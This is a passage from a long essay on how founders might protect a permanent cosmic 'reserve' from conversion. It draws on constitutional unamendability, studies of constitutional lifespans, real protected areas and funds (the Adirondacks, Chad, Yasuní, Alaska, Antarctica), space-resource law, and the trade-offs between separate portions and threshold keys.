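Replacing the whole constitution bypasses every clause in it. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if every state legislature agreed. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 instead wrote a new constitution, which took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. *Sanford Levinson's New Constitutional Settlement*, in Law & Liberty, describes the legal scholar's similar plan, in which a randomly chosen assembly of citizens would draft changes and a national referendum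 would ratify them, regardless of the amendment procedure in Article V. Even the German Basic Law, under its Article 146, expires when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

A clause can be reinterpreted without any change to its text, and Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, observes that a new reading can often change more than a formal amendment would. Vague clauses are the easiest to reinterpret, and ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* cautions that a ban on violating a constitution's "spirit" may create more uncertainty than stability. A clause protecting the reserve's "natural character" would have the same weakness. A clause that listed coordinates, masses and permitted uses of energy would leave a judge less room for reinterpretation, though it would also become outdated sooner.

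Making formal change harder seems to push people towards these other routes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts 15 amendments in the first third of the US Constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the third. *The Shrinking Constitution of Settlement* (2019) describes a growing number of people who try to challenge or circumvent the document's most rigid features without seeking an amendment. For example, several states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states join them, which would make the Electoral College irrelevant without changing the text.

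### Judges who strike down amendments

In 1973 India's Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". The case was brought by Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, who was challenging a state law that limited how much land the monastery could own. India's constitution has no unamendable clauses, so the judges inferred the limit from the document as a whole. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* explains that the judges decide what the basic structure includes one case at a time. Colombia's constitutional court has a similar doctrine, under which Congress may amend the constitution but may not replace it.

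Unlike a written clause, a court with this power could consider the combined effect of a series of amendments. It could then strike down an innocent-looking change to the voting rules because the change was meant to allow the reserve to be converted later.

But the judges need to be both independent and brave. Within days of the Kesavananda ruling, the Indian government appointed a judge from the minority as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges from the majority. At the height of the state of emergency declared by Indira Gandhi's government, the Supreme Court ruled that people the government had detained could not ask a judge to release them. In 1976, also during the emergency, parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from questioning any constitutional amendment. The court struck this down too, but not until 1980, when the emergency was over.

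Courts elsewhere have been less helpful. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts were mostly ineffective at stopping presidents from staying past their term limits, and were more likely to approve the attempt than to block it. They suggest that broad resistance movements might do more. Olmedo adds that constitutional courts in Nicaragua in 2009 and Honduras in 2015 authorized re-election even though the constitution prohibited it. A faction that captured a court with the power to strike down amendments could use that power to stop later legislatures from restoring the reserve.

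### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on how long constitutions survive comes from Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), they set out to record every national constitution since 1789, measuring each one's lifespan from the day it entered into force until it was suspended or formally replaced. In a later version of the paper, they analysed 12,454 years of national history from 185 countries, allowing for the 192 constitutions that were still in force.

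On average a constitution lasted 17 years. About 7% ended before they were two years old, half ended by 18 years, and only 19% lasted 50. If every later half-century were as dangerous as the first, the chance of lasting 500 years would be about one in 16 million. The researchers found that the risk tends to fall with age, after peaks at around ten and 35 years. But constitutions only begin to stabilize at nearly 50 years, and too few have lasted long enough after that to give a reliable estimate of the later risk. Ginsburg and Melton list only 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, that have lasted 100 years. That proportion slightly overstates the danger, because most of the 900 were written less than 100 years ago.

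The researchers also asked which constitutions last. They used each constitution's written amendment rules, such as the size of the majority and the number of bodies that must agree, to estimate how likely an amendment would be in an otherwise average country and year. They did not simply count amendments, because the same crises cause both amendments and replacements. A constitution that was easy to amend (one standard deviation above the mean) had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one equally far below the mean. Constitutions that gave a court the power of review were 43% less likely to end in any given year, while a coup more than doubled the risk. Detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, which the researchers had not expected.

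The figures on amendment measure how long whole constitutions last, so they do not show that founders should leave the reserve unentrenched. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814 largely because Norwegians have amended it so often, 316 times by its bicentenary by one count. Along the way they turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and, in 1851, repealed a ban on Jews entering the country. They could easily have repealed a clause protecting a reserve too. But if the whole constitution is hard to amend, an entrenched clause is likely to be lost when the constitution is replaced. The founders would probably do best to make the reserve clause very hard to amend and nearly everything else easy, so that people with unrelated grievances have no reason to replace the whole constitution. Several countries already set different amendment thresholds for different clauses, but the study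 did not measure how long the harder ones last.

### Why powerful people obey

Entrenchment still leaves Levinson's question of why anyone with an army would respect a written constitution. Outsiders often don't respect one. Ukraine's constitution made the country's territorial integrity unamendable, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *The Eternal Territory?* (2019) uses this case to ask what value a constitutional claim to eternity has. People inside a legal system obey it more often, and Levinson collects several explanations for this from the social sciences.

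One explanation for why constitutional settlements last is coordination. Drivers care much less about which side of the road they use than about everyone using the same one. Losers of an election may accept a result they dislike for a similar reason, if the likely alternative is civil war. The more damaging it would be to go without a settlement, or the harder it would be to negotiate another, the safer the existing one is. A related explanation is reciprocity, in which parties that expect to take turns in power leave the courts independent because each will want protection when it is out of office.

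Other mechanisms take time to build up. People invest in the rules they live under. Parties organize around an electoral system, and campaign groups that hire lawyers acquire a stake in strong courts. Levinson compares this to moving house, which is harder after several decades than after one year. Rules can also create their own defenders. America's tax deduction for mortgage interest produced a large class of homeowners and lenders who will fight to keep it. Supporters of carbon trading cite this effect as an advantage over a carbon tax, because trading creates companies that own valuable permits, while a tax mostly creates people who pay it.

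A new institution has none of this support. When the defeated Federalists filled the American courts with their allies in 1801, Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law that had created the new judgeships, began impeaching judges and frightened the Supreme Court into compliance. Very young constitutions also fail at a high rate, which fits this pattern.

These explanations suggest that an untouched reserve will be hard to defend by law, because nobody's livelihood depends on it. The residents of an inhabited reserve have a reason to defend it. The founders of an untouched one would have to create a constituency, perhaps by locating observatories and archives there, and that constituency might later lobby for permission to mine. Levinson also argues that people entrench procedures more easily than outcomes. A rule about who must agree before anybody enters the reserve may therefore outlast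 a rule that nobody may ever convert it.

Josh Chafetz, replying to Levinson, thinks this account leaves out morality. People may obey partly because they believe they ought to follow the community's decisions. That belief would help protect a reserve from the ambitious and the greedy, but less so from a faction that thinks leaving the reserve alone is a moral catastrophe.

### Voters made to order

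All of these devices rely on the difficulty of changing who the voters are. Persuading three quarters of a country takes years and often fails, and the next generation grows up with opinions of its own. Once people can copy or design minds, a faction can instead create the voters it needs for a supermajority.

Suppose the faction starts with 1% of the electorate, everyone else's numbers stay the same, and every copy gets a vote. To reach a threshold *t*, the faction needs *t*/(1 − *t*) times as many votes as its opponents. The table shows how many times it would have to double.

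| Share of the vote required | Doublings needed |
|---|---|
| Over half | 7 |
| Two thirds | 8 |
| Three quarters | 9 |
| 99% | 14 |
| 99.99% | 20 |

Raising the threshold from three quarters to 99% would make legitimate revision nearly impossible for an ordinary electorate, but the faction would need only five more doublings to reach it. Opponents could copy themselves too, but then the result would depend on who copied faster, and both sides would use up matter and energy to run voters. A small group could also copy itself to block a change that nearly everyone else wanted. Under the three-quarters threshold, a group starting with 1% of the vote would need only six doublings to hold the more than a quarter required to block it.

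Designing the preferences of new beings is subtler than copying existing ones, because it works without any increase in numbers. In the Forethought essay that introduced lock-in escape velocity, MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator would then not need to suppress dissent, since the population would sincerely approve of the regime. MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who fills every seat in the Politburo with copies of himself. If copies of one person ran every institution, a rule requiring several institutions to agree would require only that person's agreement. MacAskill thinks people might also fix their own beliefs permanently, some from zeal and others under social pressure.

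Fixed beliefs would also undermine the requirement for two votes with an election in between. If the faction has a one in ten chance of winning each vote, and the votes are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of winning both. But if the same voters take part each time and cannot change their minds, the second vote adds almost no protection.

Separate units give some protection, because a unit with a trillion copies still has one vote on ratification. The faction could respond by sending a few copies to every thinly populated unit, or by creating more units. In the United States, Congress can admit new states by ordinary legislation. A 2020 note in the *Harvard Law Review* proposed splitting most of Washington, DC, into 127 states so that their votes could help amend the Constitution. A charter for the reserve would therefore have to fix the number of units, or at least give new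 ones no say over the reserve.

The constitution would also have to fix the total number of votes within each unit. One way is to split a person's vote equally between them and their copies. If someone made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so a faction couldn't gain votes by copying its members. Newly designed minds could vote only if an existing voter gave them part of a vote. These rules would stop anyone from manufacturing a majority, but they would be very unfair. If the population grew a millionfold, nearly everyone alive might have no real say. Jefferson objected to the dead ruling the living, and his objection would also apply to rule by founders who were still alive.

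With a fixed voter roll, the faction also knows exactly how many votes it has to buy. Suppose the reserve is the Milky Way, with at least 100 billion stars, and opening it requires three quarters of 10 billion votes. The faction could set aside 1% of the stars as payment and offer one star for every seven or eight votes.

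## What has happened to real reserves

Governments have set aside forests, oil fields, money and Antarctica, and later governments have often wanted to use them. Most of the pressure came from people who wanted timber, oil or cash, so these cases show more about how well protection withstands greed and emergencies than about how well it withstands a faction with a moral cause.

### Parks that lose their protection

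The broadest evidence is about national parks, wildlife refuges and other protected areas. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted three kinds of legal change that weakened them. Downgrading relaxes the rules on what people may do in an area, downsizing shrinks the area, and degazettement abolishes it. The researchers searched archives and consulted experts on the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, then added existing records from 66 other countries.

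They found 3,749 such changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018: 2,705 downgrades, 698 downsizings and 346 abolitions. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and relaxed the rules on another 1.66 million. Of the changes with a known cause, 62% were for industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mining, logging and dams. Another 28% involved local pressures, such as settlements and land claims.

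The chance that any one area will lose protection is harder to estimate. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement*, a study of the threat to famous parks, puts the number of protected areas worldwide at over 200,000. The known changes affected 3,048 of them, or about 1.5%. But researchers have searched few countries thoroughly for such changes, and some of those have much higher rates. Governments had weakened 20% of the protected areas on land in Australia and 43% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Bolivia's rate was only 5%, partly because the country allows extraction in some protected areas from the start, so a later drilling permit doesn't count as a downgrade.

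The number of changes is also a poor guide to the damage. Of the 269 in the United States, 186 came from a 2016 regulation that let Native American tribes gather plants for traditional uses if the gathering did no significant ecological harm. Many people would call that a legitimate revision. In 2017, by contrast, one presidential decision cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85%.

Worldwide, 89% of the changes came from legal acts that affected several areas at once. Dividing a reserve into a thousand parks would therefore give little protection if one legislature could open them all.

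About 78% of the changes date from 2000 or later. This doesn't prove that each area has become less safe, because there are far more protected areas now, and recent records are probably easier to find.

Governments later reversed 24% of the changes. President Biden restored Bears Ears in 2021, for example. But Golden Kroner and colleagues warn that restoring protection may not bring back lost habitat. It also would not recover matter that a faction had already converted.

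Repeated attempts to open a reserve can eventually succeed. In 2017, after 114 failed proposals over 30 years, Congress approved oil and gas development in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge as part of a bill that was mainly about taxes. Golden Kroner and colleagues suggest requiring legislators to consider such proposals separately from other policies, and requiring approval from at least the level of government that created the protected area. A reserve's charter could include both rules. Even when the law allows exploitation, it may not be worthwhile. Nobody bid when the US government offered drilling leases in the refuge in January 2025.

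Protected areas also lose what they protect even when their legal status doesn't change. *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas* cites an estimate that about 13.6% of the world's forest loss between 2001 and 2020 happened inside protected areas. Mining without permits caused some of this loss, none of which is included in the figures on legal changes.

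### New York's "forever wild" forest

New York State created its Forest Preserve in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains in 1885, through a statute that said the land should stay wild forever. But in 1893 the legislature allowed timber sales there. The next year, according to the New York State Bar Association, voters amended the state constitution to say that the land "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands".

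The first challenge came soon after, in 1896, when voters rejected an amendment to allow timber production, 710,505 to 321,486, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Forest Preserve, Amendment 1 (1896)*.

The clause is not especially hard to amend. The legislature needs only a simple majority in two successive sessions to put an amendment to the voters, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Constitution*. But the clause is so strict that even small projects require an amendment. According to Ballotpedia's *New York Forest Preserve Land Bank Amendment (2017)*, the state needs a ballot measure each time it or a local government wants to use the land for roads, wells or other amenities. A logging company that won over the legislature would still have to persuade millions of people, most of whom live far from the mountains and would gain nothing from the logging.

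Voters do approve some changes. *Article XIV, Section 1 of NYS Constitution has been amended 17 times*, a tally by the campaign group Protect the Adirondacks, covers 1938 to 2017. Five of the amendments came in the last decade of that period, including one in 2017 that allowed bicycle paths and utility lines along existing highways. According to Ballotpedia's *List of New York ballot measures*, voters approved another amendment in 2025 that let the state use 323 acres for a winter sports complex and required it to preserve at least 2,500 acres of forest.

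The swaps seem to have done little to erode a preserve of about three million acres, but they work only while there is wild land outside it to add. A civilization that had already converted everything outside its reserve would have nothing comparable to offer in exchange.

The courts have enforced the clause against the state itself. New York planned about 27 miles of snowmobile trails that would have required cutting down thousands of trees. In *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (2021), Judge Rivera wrote for the state's highest court that the trails violated the clause and would need a constitutional amendment. Protect the Adirondacks, a campaign group, could sue because the state constitution lets citizens sue over violations with a court's permission.

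The New York State Bar Association (2020) reports that the preserve has widespread public support. Hikers, hunters and owners of nearby cabins have reasons to defend it. Merchants also supported it at the beginning because they feared that logging would reduce the water supply to the state's canals.

### Chad's fund for future generations

In 1999 Chad passed a law on how to spend its future oil revenue. The law assigned ten percent of royalties and dividends to a Future Generations Fund, and most of the rest to health, education, roads and other priorities. The World Bank made these arrangements a condition of its support for an export pipeline. The oil companies agreed to pay Chad's revenue into an escrow account in London, where the Bank could block withdrawals. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation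 Group, describes what happened next.

Oil money began arriving in late 2003, sooner than expected, and then prices rose sharply. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. In 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to a looser law, and the Bank urged it to give the existing arrangements time to work. Chad amended the law anyway on 29 December. The changes abolished the fund, released the $36 million in it and added security to the list of priorities. President Déby ratified them in January 2006, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*.

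The government was fighting a rebellion in the east. The International Crisis Group reports that the government justified taking money meant for future generations by citing "the current threats on future generations". Guardians might make the same argument for opening a reserve in an emergency, since they can't protect it if they lose a war.

The Bank responded within about a week by freezing the London account and suspending its payments to Chad, including about $124 million in development funds, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). The government then threatened the oil companies, which for a time stopped paying into the account. One person told the Bank's evaluators that the arrangement had turned out to give the money very little protection.

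Later in 2006 the Bank accepted the end of the fund. In return, the government promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, this time not counting security. It spent about 58% in 2007. In 2008 the Bank asked for its loans back and left Chad's oil sector.

The evaluators mainly blame the government's lack of commitment, while the government blames the war. The shift in power that Fearon and Powell describe is also consistent with what happened. Chad needed the Bank to get the pipeline built, but once the oil was flowing, it brought in far more money than all of Chad's foreign aid. The fund's intended beneficiaries had no way to object, since many of them were not yet born.

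The law was in force for more than six years, but for the first four there was almost no oil money to fight over. After the money arrived, the fund lasted about two years. Similarly, a reserve might survive for a million years because nobody knew how to convert it, but that would be little evidence of how long it would last once somebody did.

### The oil under Yasuní

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if the rest of the world paid. He asked for $3.6 billion, half the market value of the more than 840 million barrels there, according to PBS (2013). DW's *Ecuador drops drilling objection* reports that donors gave about $13.3 million over six years, less than half a percent of the target. Every country could benefit from an intact forest while leaving others to pay.

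Correa abandoned the offer in August 2013. Ecuador's constitution banned oil extraction in protected areas but allowed exceptions in the national interest, so he asked the National Assembly for one. Drilling began in 2016.

In 2013, a citizens' group called YASunidos began collecting signatures for a referendum on oil extraction in Ecuador's Yasuni National Park. Election officials rejected more than half of the signatures, and the Constitutional Court did not let the vote go ahead until 2023. More than 5.2 million people then voted to keep the oil in the ground and 3.6 million voted against, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023).

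The court gave the government until August 2024 to withdraw. ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* reported that the government asked that month for at least another five years and five months. Its latest plan runs until 2034, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to close the block by March 2026 to protect two Indigenous peoples who live there in voluntary isolation. In Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026), published in May, the president of the Waorani people says the government has closed only 10 of the 247 wells.

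An electoral tribunal also fined two members of the campaign group YASunidos a total of about $18,000 over their campaign accounts. The group says the discrepancy was 39 cents. In September 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear their challenge, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *YASunidos anuncia que llevará a instancias internacionales sanciones por consulta del Yasuní* (2026).

Ecuador's government has strong reasons to delay closing the fields. According to Inside Climate News' *This Country Voted to Keep Oil in the Ground. Will It Happen?*, the state oil company estimates that closing them would cost just under $14 billion over two decades. President Noboa argues that the country needs the money to fight criminal gangs.

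The timing of the referendum also mattered. Before 2016 the government could have complied by doing nothing, but after 2023 it had to dismantle a working oil field and give up the income. Ecuador's government can ignore the voters and keep pumping oil, whereas New York's can't lawfully build its trail if it ignores them. Founders should therefore make sure the reserve stays closed when officials fail to act.

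### Alaska's protected principal

Oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling leases at Prudhoe Bay in 1969, and the state spent it within a few years. Many residents thought it had wasted the money. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state may use the principal only for income-producing investments. The earnings go into the general budget unless a law directs them elsewhere.

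This has protected the principal for 50 years. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, in a state with fewer than 750,000 people. Since 1982 Alaska has used some of the earnings to pay nearly every resident an annual dividend, which gives them a personal interest in the fund. When legislators held an advisory vote in 1999 on spending some of the earnings on government, 83% voted no.

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska ran large deficits. Politicians could not spend the Permanent Fund's principal, so they turned to its earnings. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that dividends depend on the annual budget like any other spending. A 2018 law allows the state to withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and these withdrawals now pay for much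 of the government. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

The constitution protects the principal's dollar value but not its purchasing power. The legislature has to vote to add money for inflation, and in some years it has not done so.

A reserve could lose its value in a similar way. Suppose the charter forbids anyone to dismantle a star but lets ordinary politics decide how its light is used. A faction could use all the light for optimized experience without breaking the charter, and after billions of years the guardians would have only a burnt-out star.

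Beneficiaries may also defend their own income more keenly than they defend the fund itself. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship of Alaska in 2018 after promising much larger dividends from the state's Permanent Fund. People with a stake in a reserve might likewise campaign to use it up faster.

### The ban on mining in Antarctica

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica by treaty adopted a convention setting rules for mining there. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it, and the countries agreed to a ban instead. The resulting Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

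The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until 2048, changing it takes the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the 29 countries that now have a vote under the Antarctic Treaty. From then on, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol. The conference could adopt a change by a majority that included three quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. The change would take effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 from 1991. The ban would also have to stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

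Any of the 26 could therefore block mining, but could not stop the others from leaving the protocol. If the conference adopted a change to the ban and it had not taken effect within three years, any country could give notice and leave two years later. The United States refused to sign without this exit. A country that wanted to mine would first have to persuade most of the others at the conference, and everyone else would then have at least five years' warning. An exit like this might also make a faction more willing to tolerate a reserve.

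So far no country has had much reason to leave the protocol. Antarctica's ice averages about two kilometres thick, and the same minerals are cheaper to get almost anywhere else. Like Chad's law before 2003, the ban has not yet been seriously tested. But Russian ships have surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for signs of oil and gas. Russia describes this as scientific research, which the protocol allows.

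### Who owns a dismantled asteroid

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers some of the matter a real reserve might contain. Article II provides that outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Nobody has amended Article II, but several governments have interpreted it narrowly.

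On that reading, a country cannot own the Moon, but a company can own what it mines there. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. Critics reply that permanently removing part of a celestial body appropriates it "by use". A 2015 US law entitles the country's citizens to own and sell resources they obtain in space, while disclaiming any sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for a dollar, largely to establish that such sales were acceptable.

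The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, extended this reading. They affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for temporary safety zones around operations, which some critics see as a step towards territorial claims. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not.

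The alternative, the Moon Agreement of 1979, has lost support. It would prevent anyone from owning resources still in the ground and calls for an international system to govern their extraction. None of the leading space powers has ratified it. Saudi Arabia, which had joined, signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the agreement in January 2024. A United Nations working group is due to finish recommended principles on space resources in 2027.

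The narrow reading may be reasonable for a mine that takes a few thousand tonnes of ice, but it would make the ban almost useless against conversion. A faction could take an asteroid apart completely, own every tonne as an extracted resource, and truthfully say it had never claimed the asteroid. A charter for a reserve would need to limit how much matter anyone could remove as well as who could claim territory.

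### Why some reserves lasted longer than others

Six well-known cases can't give a hazard rate for a reserve. The oldest has lasted only about 130 years, some are well known because they failed dramatically, and all relied on human institutions. They are more useful for comparing how the protections worked.

Organized beneficiaries seem to help most when they have a legal way to stop a violation. New York's campaigners could ask a court to block the snowmobile trails before the state built them. Ecuador's campaigners were at least as determined and won a national vote, but then had to persuade a reluctant government to act. Chad's future generations had no organization and could not vote.

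Clear boundaries also help, because a judge can see whether the state has cut down trees or spent the principal, while people can argue for decades over what counts as "appropriation". Chad's list of priorities was easy to stretch, and the exception for Ecuador's national interest could cover almost anything. But people can still ignore a clear boundary, as they have in Ecuador, where everyone knows where the wells are.

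The outside enforcers in these cases were fairly weak. The World Bank lost most of its influence over Chad once the country had other money, and the Inter-American Court cannot close an oil well. In Antarctica, the countries that made the ban enforce it on one another. That may be a better arrangement, though so far few of them have wanted to break the ban. To protect a reserve, an outside enforcer would need to control something the guardians would still want after becoming rich and powerful.

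How badly a government needs what is in the reserve may matter more than any of these. New York is a rich state that can manage without the timber, and Antarctica's minerals are not yet worth mining. Chad and Ecuador gave way over oil that paid for a large part of what their governments did. In Alaska the trouble came when the oil price fell, because the state suddenly needed other income. A converting faction might feel it needed the reserve more than any of these governments needed oil or money, and the pressure might grow as it used up everything else.

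## Distributed ownership

One tax bill opened the Arctic refuge to drilling, and one change to a law abolished Chad's fund. Founders who fear a single bad decision could divide the reserve into portions, each with its own holder, or keep it whole and require several holders to agree before anyone opens it. Both arrangements are decentralized, but they fail in different ways.

### Separate portions and shared keys

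Suppose there are nine holders, each with an independent 10% chance of falling under a converting faction's control in a given century.

If each holder has a separate portion, the faction converts the portions of the holders it captures. On average it gets 10% of the reserve. It has a 61% chance of getting at least one portion, but only a one in a billion chance of getting all nine.

If the holders share control, each has a key and any five keys open the whole reserve, so the faction must control at least five holders to get any of it. The chance of this is the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 5 to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders out of nine. The sum is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100.

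With shared keys, a civilization loses less than a tenth of a percent of the reserve on average. With separate portions, it loses a hundred times as much on average but is nearly a million times less likely to lose everything. A civilization that values resources in strict proportion to their amount should prefer shared keys. One that mainly wants some place where humans and animals can go on living might prefer separate portions, since a ninth of a galaxy is plenty for that.

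The number of keys required also matters because holders can die out or lose their keys, and if too few keys remain, nobody can open the reserve even for a good reason. The table gives the chance of each failure over a century, assuming each holder has a 10% chance of being captured and, in a separate calculation, a 10% chance of disappearing.

| Keys required | Faction can open the reserve | Nobody can open the reserve |
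|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 3 in a million |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 in a million | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

Requiring all nine keys makes capture almost impossible, but it would probably rule out legitimate revision within a century.

These figures cover only one century, and captured holders may stay captured. If nobody replaces them, each holder has an even chance of having been captured after about 660 years, and the faction then has an even chance of controlling at least five. If somebody notices and replaces every captured holder at the end of each century, the reserve has an even chance of lasting about 78,000 years. Replacement therefore protects the reserve far more than adding a few holders would. It is also dangerous, because a faction that controls the replacement procedure can appoint its own people without capturing anybody.

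### When the holders fail together

The results so far apply only if holders are captured independently. If there is also a 2% chance per century that a single shock captures all nine at once, the chance of losing a five-of-nine reserve rises 23-fold, to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1% per century. The reserve's median lifetime falls from 78,000 years to about 3,300. If each holder keeps a separate portion instead, the average loss per century rises only from 10% to 11.8%, but the chance of losing everything rises from one in a billion to 2%.

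Independence between the holders matters more than their number. Adding holders does very little to reduce this risk, which is still 2.0% per century with 99 holders and a 50-key rule. Keeping nine holders and halving the chance of the shared shock reduces it to 1.1%.

Adding holders can make the reserve less secure. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. If each holder independently has a 60% chance of eventually joining the faction, the faction has a 73% chance of gaining a majority of nine holders and about a 98% chance of gaining a majority of 99.

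Nine holders could all be captured at once if they live under one legislature, which is how most protected areas lose their protection. The same could happen if they are copies of one person or take advice from the same AI system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers the AI version of this problem. It proposes sending a guardian AI with every spacecraft that leaves the solar system, and concedes that identical guardians would all have the same bugs. Different designs would avoid this, but adding more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

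That trade-off is severe in the case Forethought considers, because a single rogue star system might be able to destroy everything else. A reserve's founders can accept more variety among holders. With nine holders, one flawed holder loses a ninth of the reserve if each holds a separate portion, and none of it if five have to agree.

All nine holders could also accept conversion because of a good argument, without bribes or threats. Whether the founders should regret this depends on how the holders were persuaded. If nine societies with different histories each examined the case and accepted it, their agreement would be evidence that the case was sound, but if all nine had read the same AI system's summary, their agreement would count for about as much as one opinion. Independence therefore makes the reserve harder to capture and a decision to open it more credible.

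### How the keys work, and how to buy them

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several holders. To let any five of nine holders recover the key, someone picks a random polynomial of degree four whose value at zero is the key, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Any five points determine the curve and therefore the key, but with only four, every possible key is still equally likely. This is exactly true because the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers. The scheme doesn't rely on any calculation being difficult, so even a superintelligent AI with four of the points would learn nothing about the key from them.

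Anyone who brings five shares together has the complete secret from then on, so a reserve would do better with threshold signatures, a related method in which the holders jointly approve a command without ever assembling the key. Thieves may also collect shares slowly, but the holders can prevent this by periodically exchanging their shares for new ones, since old shares don't combine with new ones.

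A larger problem is that cryptography protects information, not matter. A faction with mining ships could take apart a reserved asteroid without the keys. The keys matter only if whatever guards the reserve obeys commands from five holders and resists everybody else.

The faction could also buy the keys, perhaps very cheaply. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2007) showed how to bribe a committee for almost nothing. Suppose each holder would lose something they value at $100 if the reserve were opened. The faction promises to pay any holder who agrees to open it $101 if exactly four others agree, and $1 otherwise. A holder who expects fewer than four others to agree gains $1 by agreeing, because the reserve stays shut. One who expects exactly four others to agree gets $101 for a loss of $100. One who expects five or more to agree will lose the $100 anyway, so agreeing still gains them $1. All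 nine therefore agree, and because no single key is decisive, the faction pays each holder only $1 and opens the reserve for $9.

A secret ballot would defeat this offer, because the faction couldn't tell whom to pay. But it would also prevent everyone else from learning which holders had sided with the faction. Owners of separate portions are not vulnerable to the same offer. An owner who refuses to sell keeps their portion whatever the others do, so the faction has to offer each owner a price they prefer to keeping it.

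### How scattered holdings end up in few hands

Over a long period, though, many owners may sell at a price they like. The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are more patient than others, the patient ones will end up with the wealth. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, the household that discounts the future least eventually owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

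A simple case shows why. Under standard assumptions, the wealth of an owner who lives off investments grows at a rate of *r* − *ρ*, where *r* is the return on investments and *ρ* is the rate at which the owner discounts the future. Everyone earns the same *r*, so the ratio between two owners' wealth grows at the difference between their discount rates. If two owners start with equal shares, and one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 2%, the first will have about 100 times as much as the second after 460 years and about 1,100 times as much after 700, even though neither has cheated and both have got what they wanted at every step.

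This is a problem for a reserve because people who favor conversion have unusually good reasons to be patient. Someone who values every galaxy of hedonium as much as the last should keep investing for as long as it lets them buy more, whereas someone who wants a pleasant life has little use for a second galaxy. Conservationists might also save up to buy galaxies, but they would have to be just as patient and just as hard to satisfy.

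Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the paper on growth and existential risk discussed earlier, said he was already saving money to buy galaxies. They might not be expensive. The part of the universe that humanity could reach may contain about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. If all of that matter were worth as much as everything people own today, roughly $500 trillion, a galaxy the size of ours would cost about $25,000.

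Russia's privatization in the 1990s is the usual warning about handing out tradable shares. From late 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and had no idea what the shares were worth, and in early 1993 vouchers traded for about half their face value. A decade later a couple of dozen business groups controlled more than a third of Russian industry. The vouchers did little to prevent this concentration, though free trade in them was only one of its causes. Managers also had big advantages in buying shares in their own companies, and in 1995 the government handed some of the best oil and metals firms to a few bankers through rigged auctions.

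### AI 2040 and the waiting period

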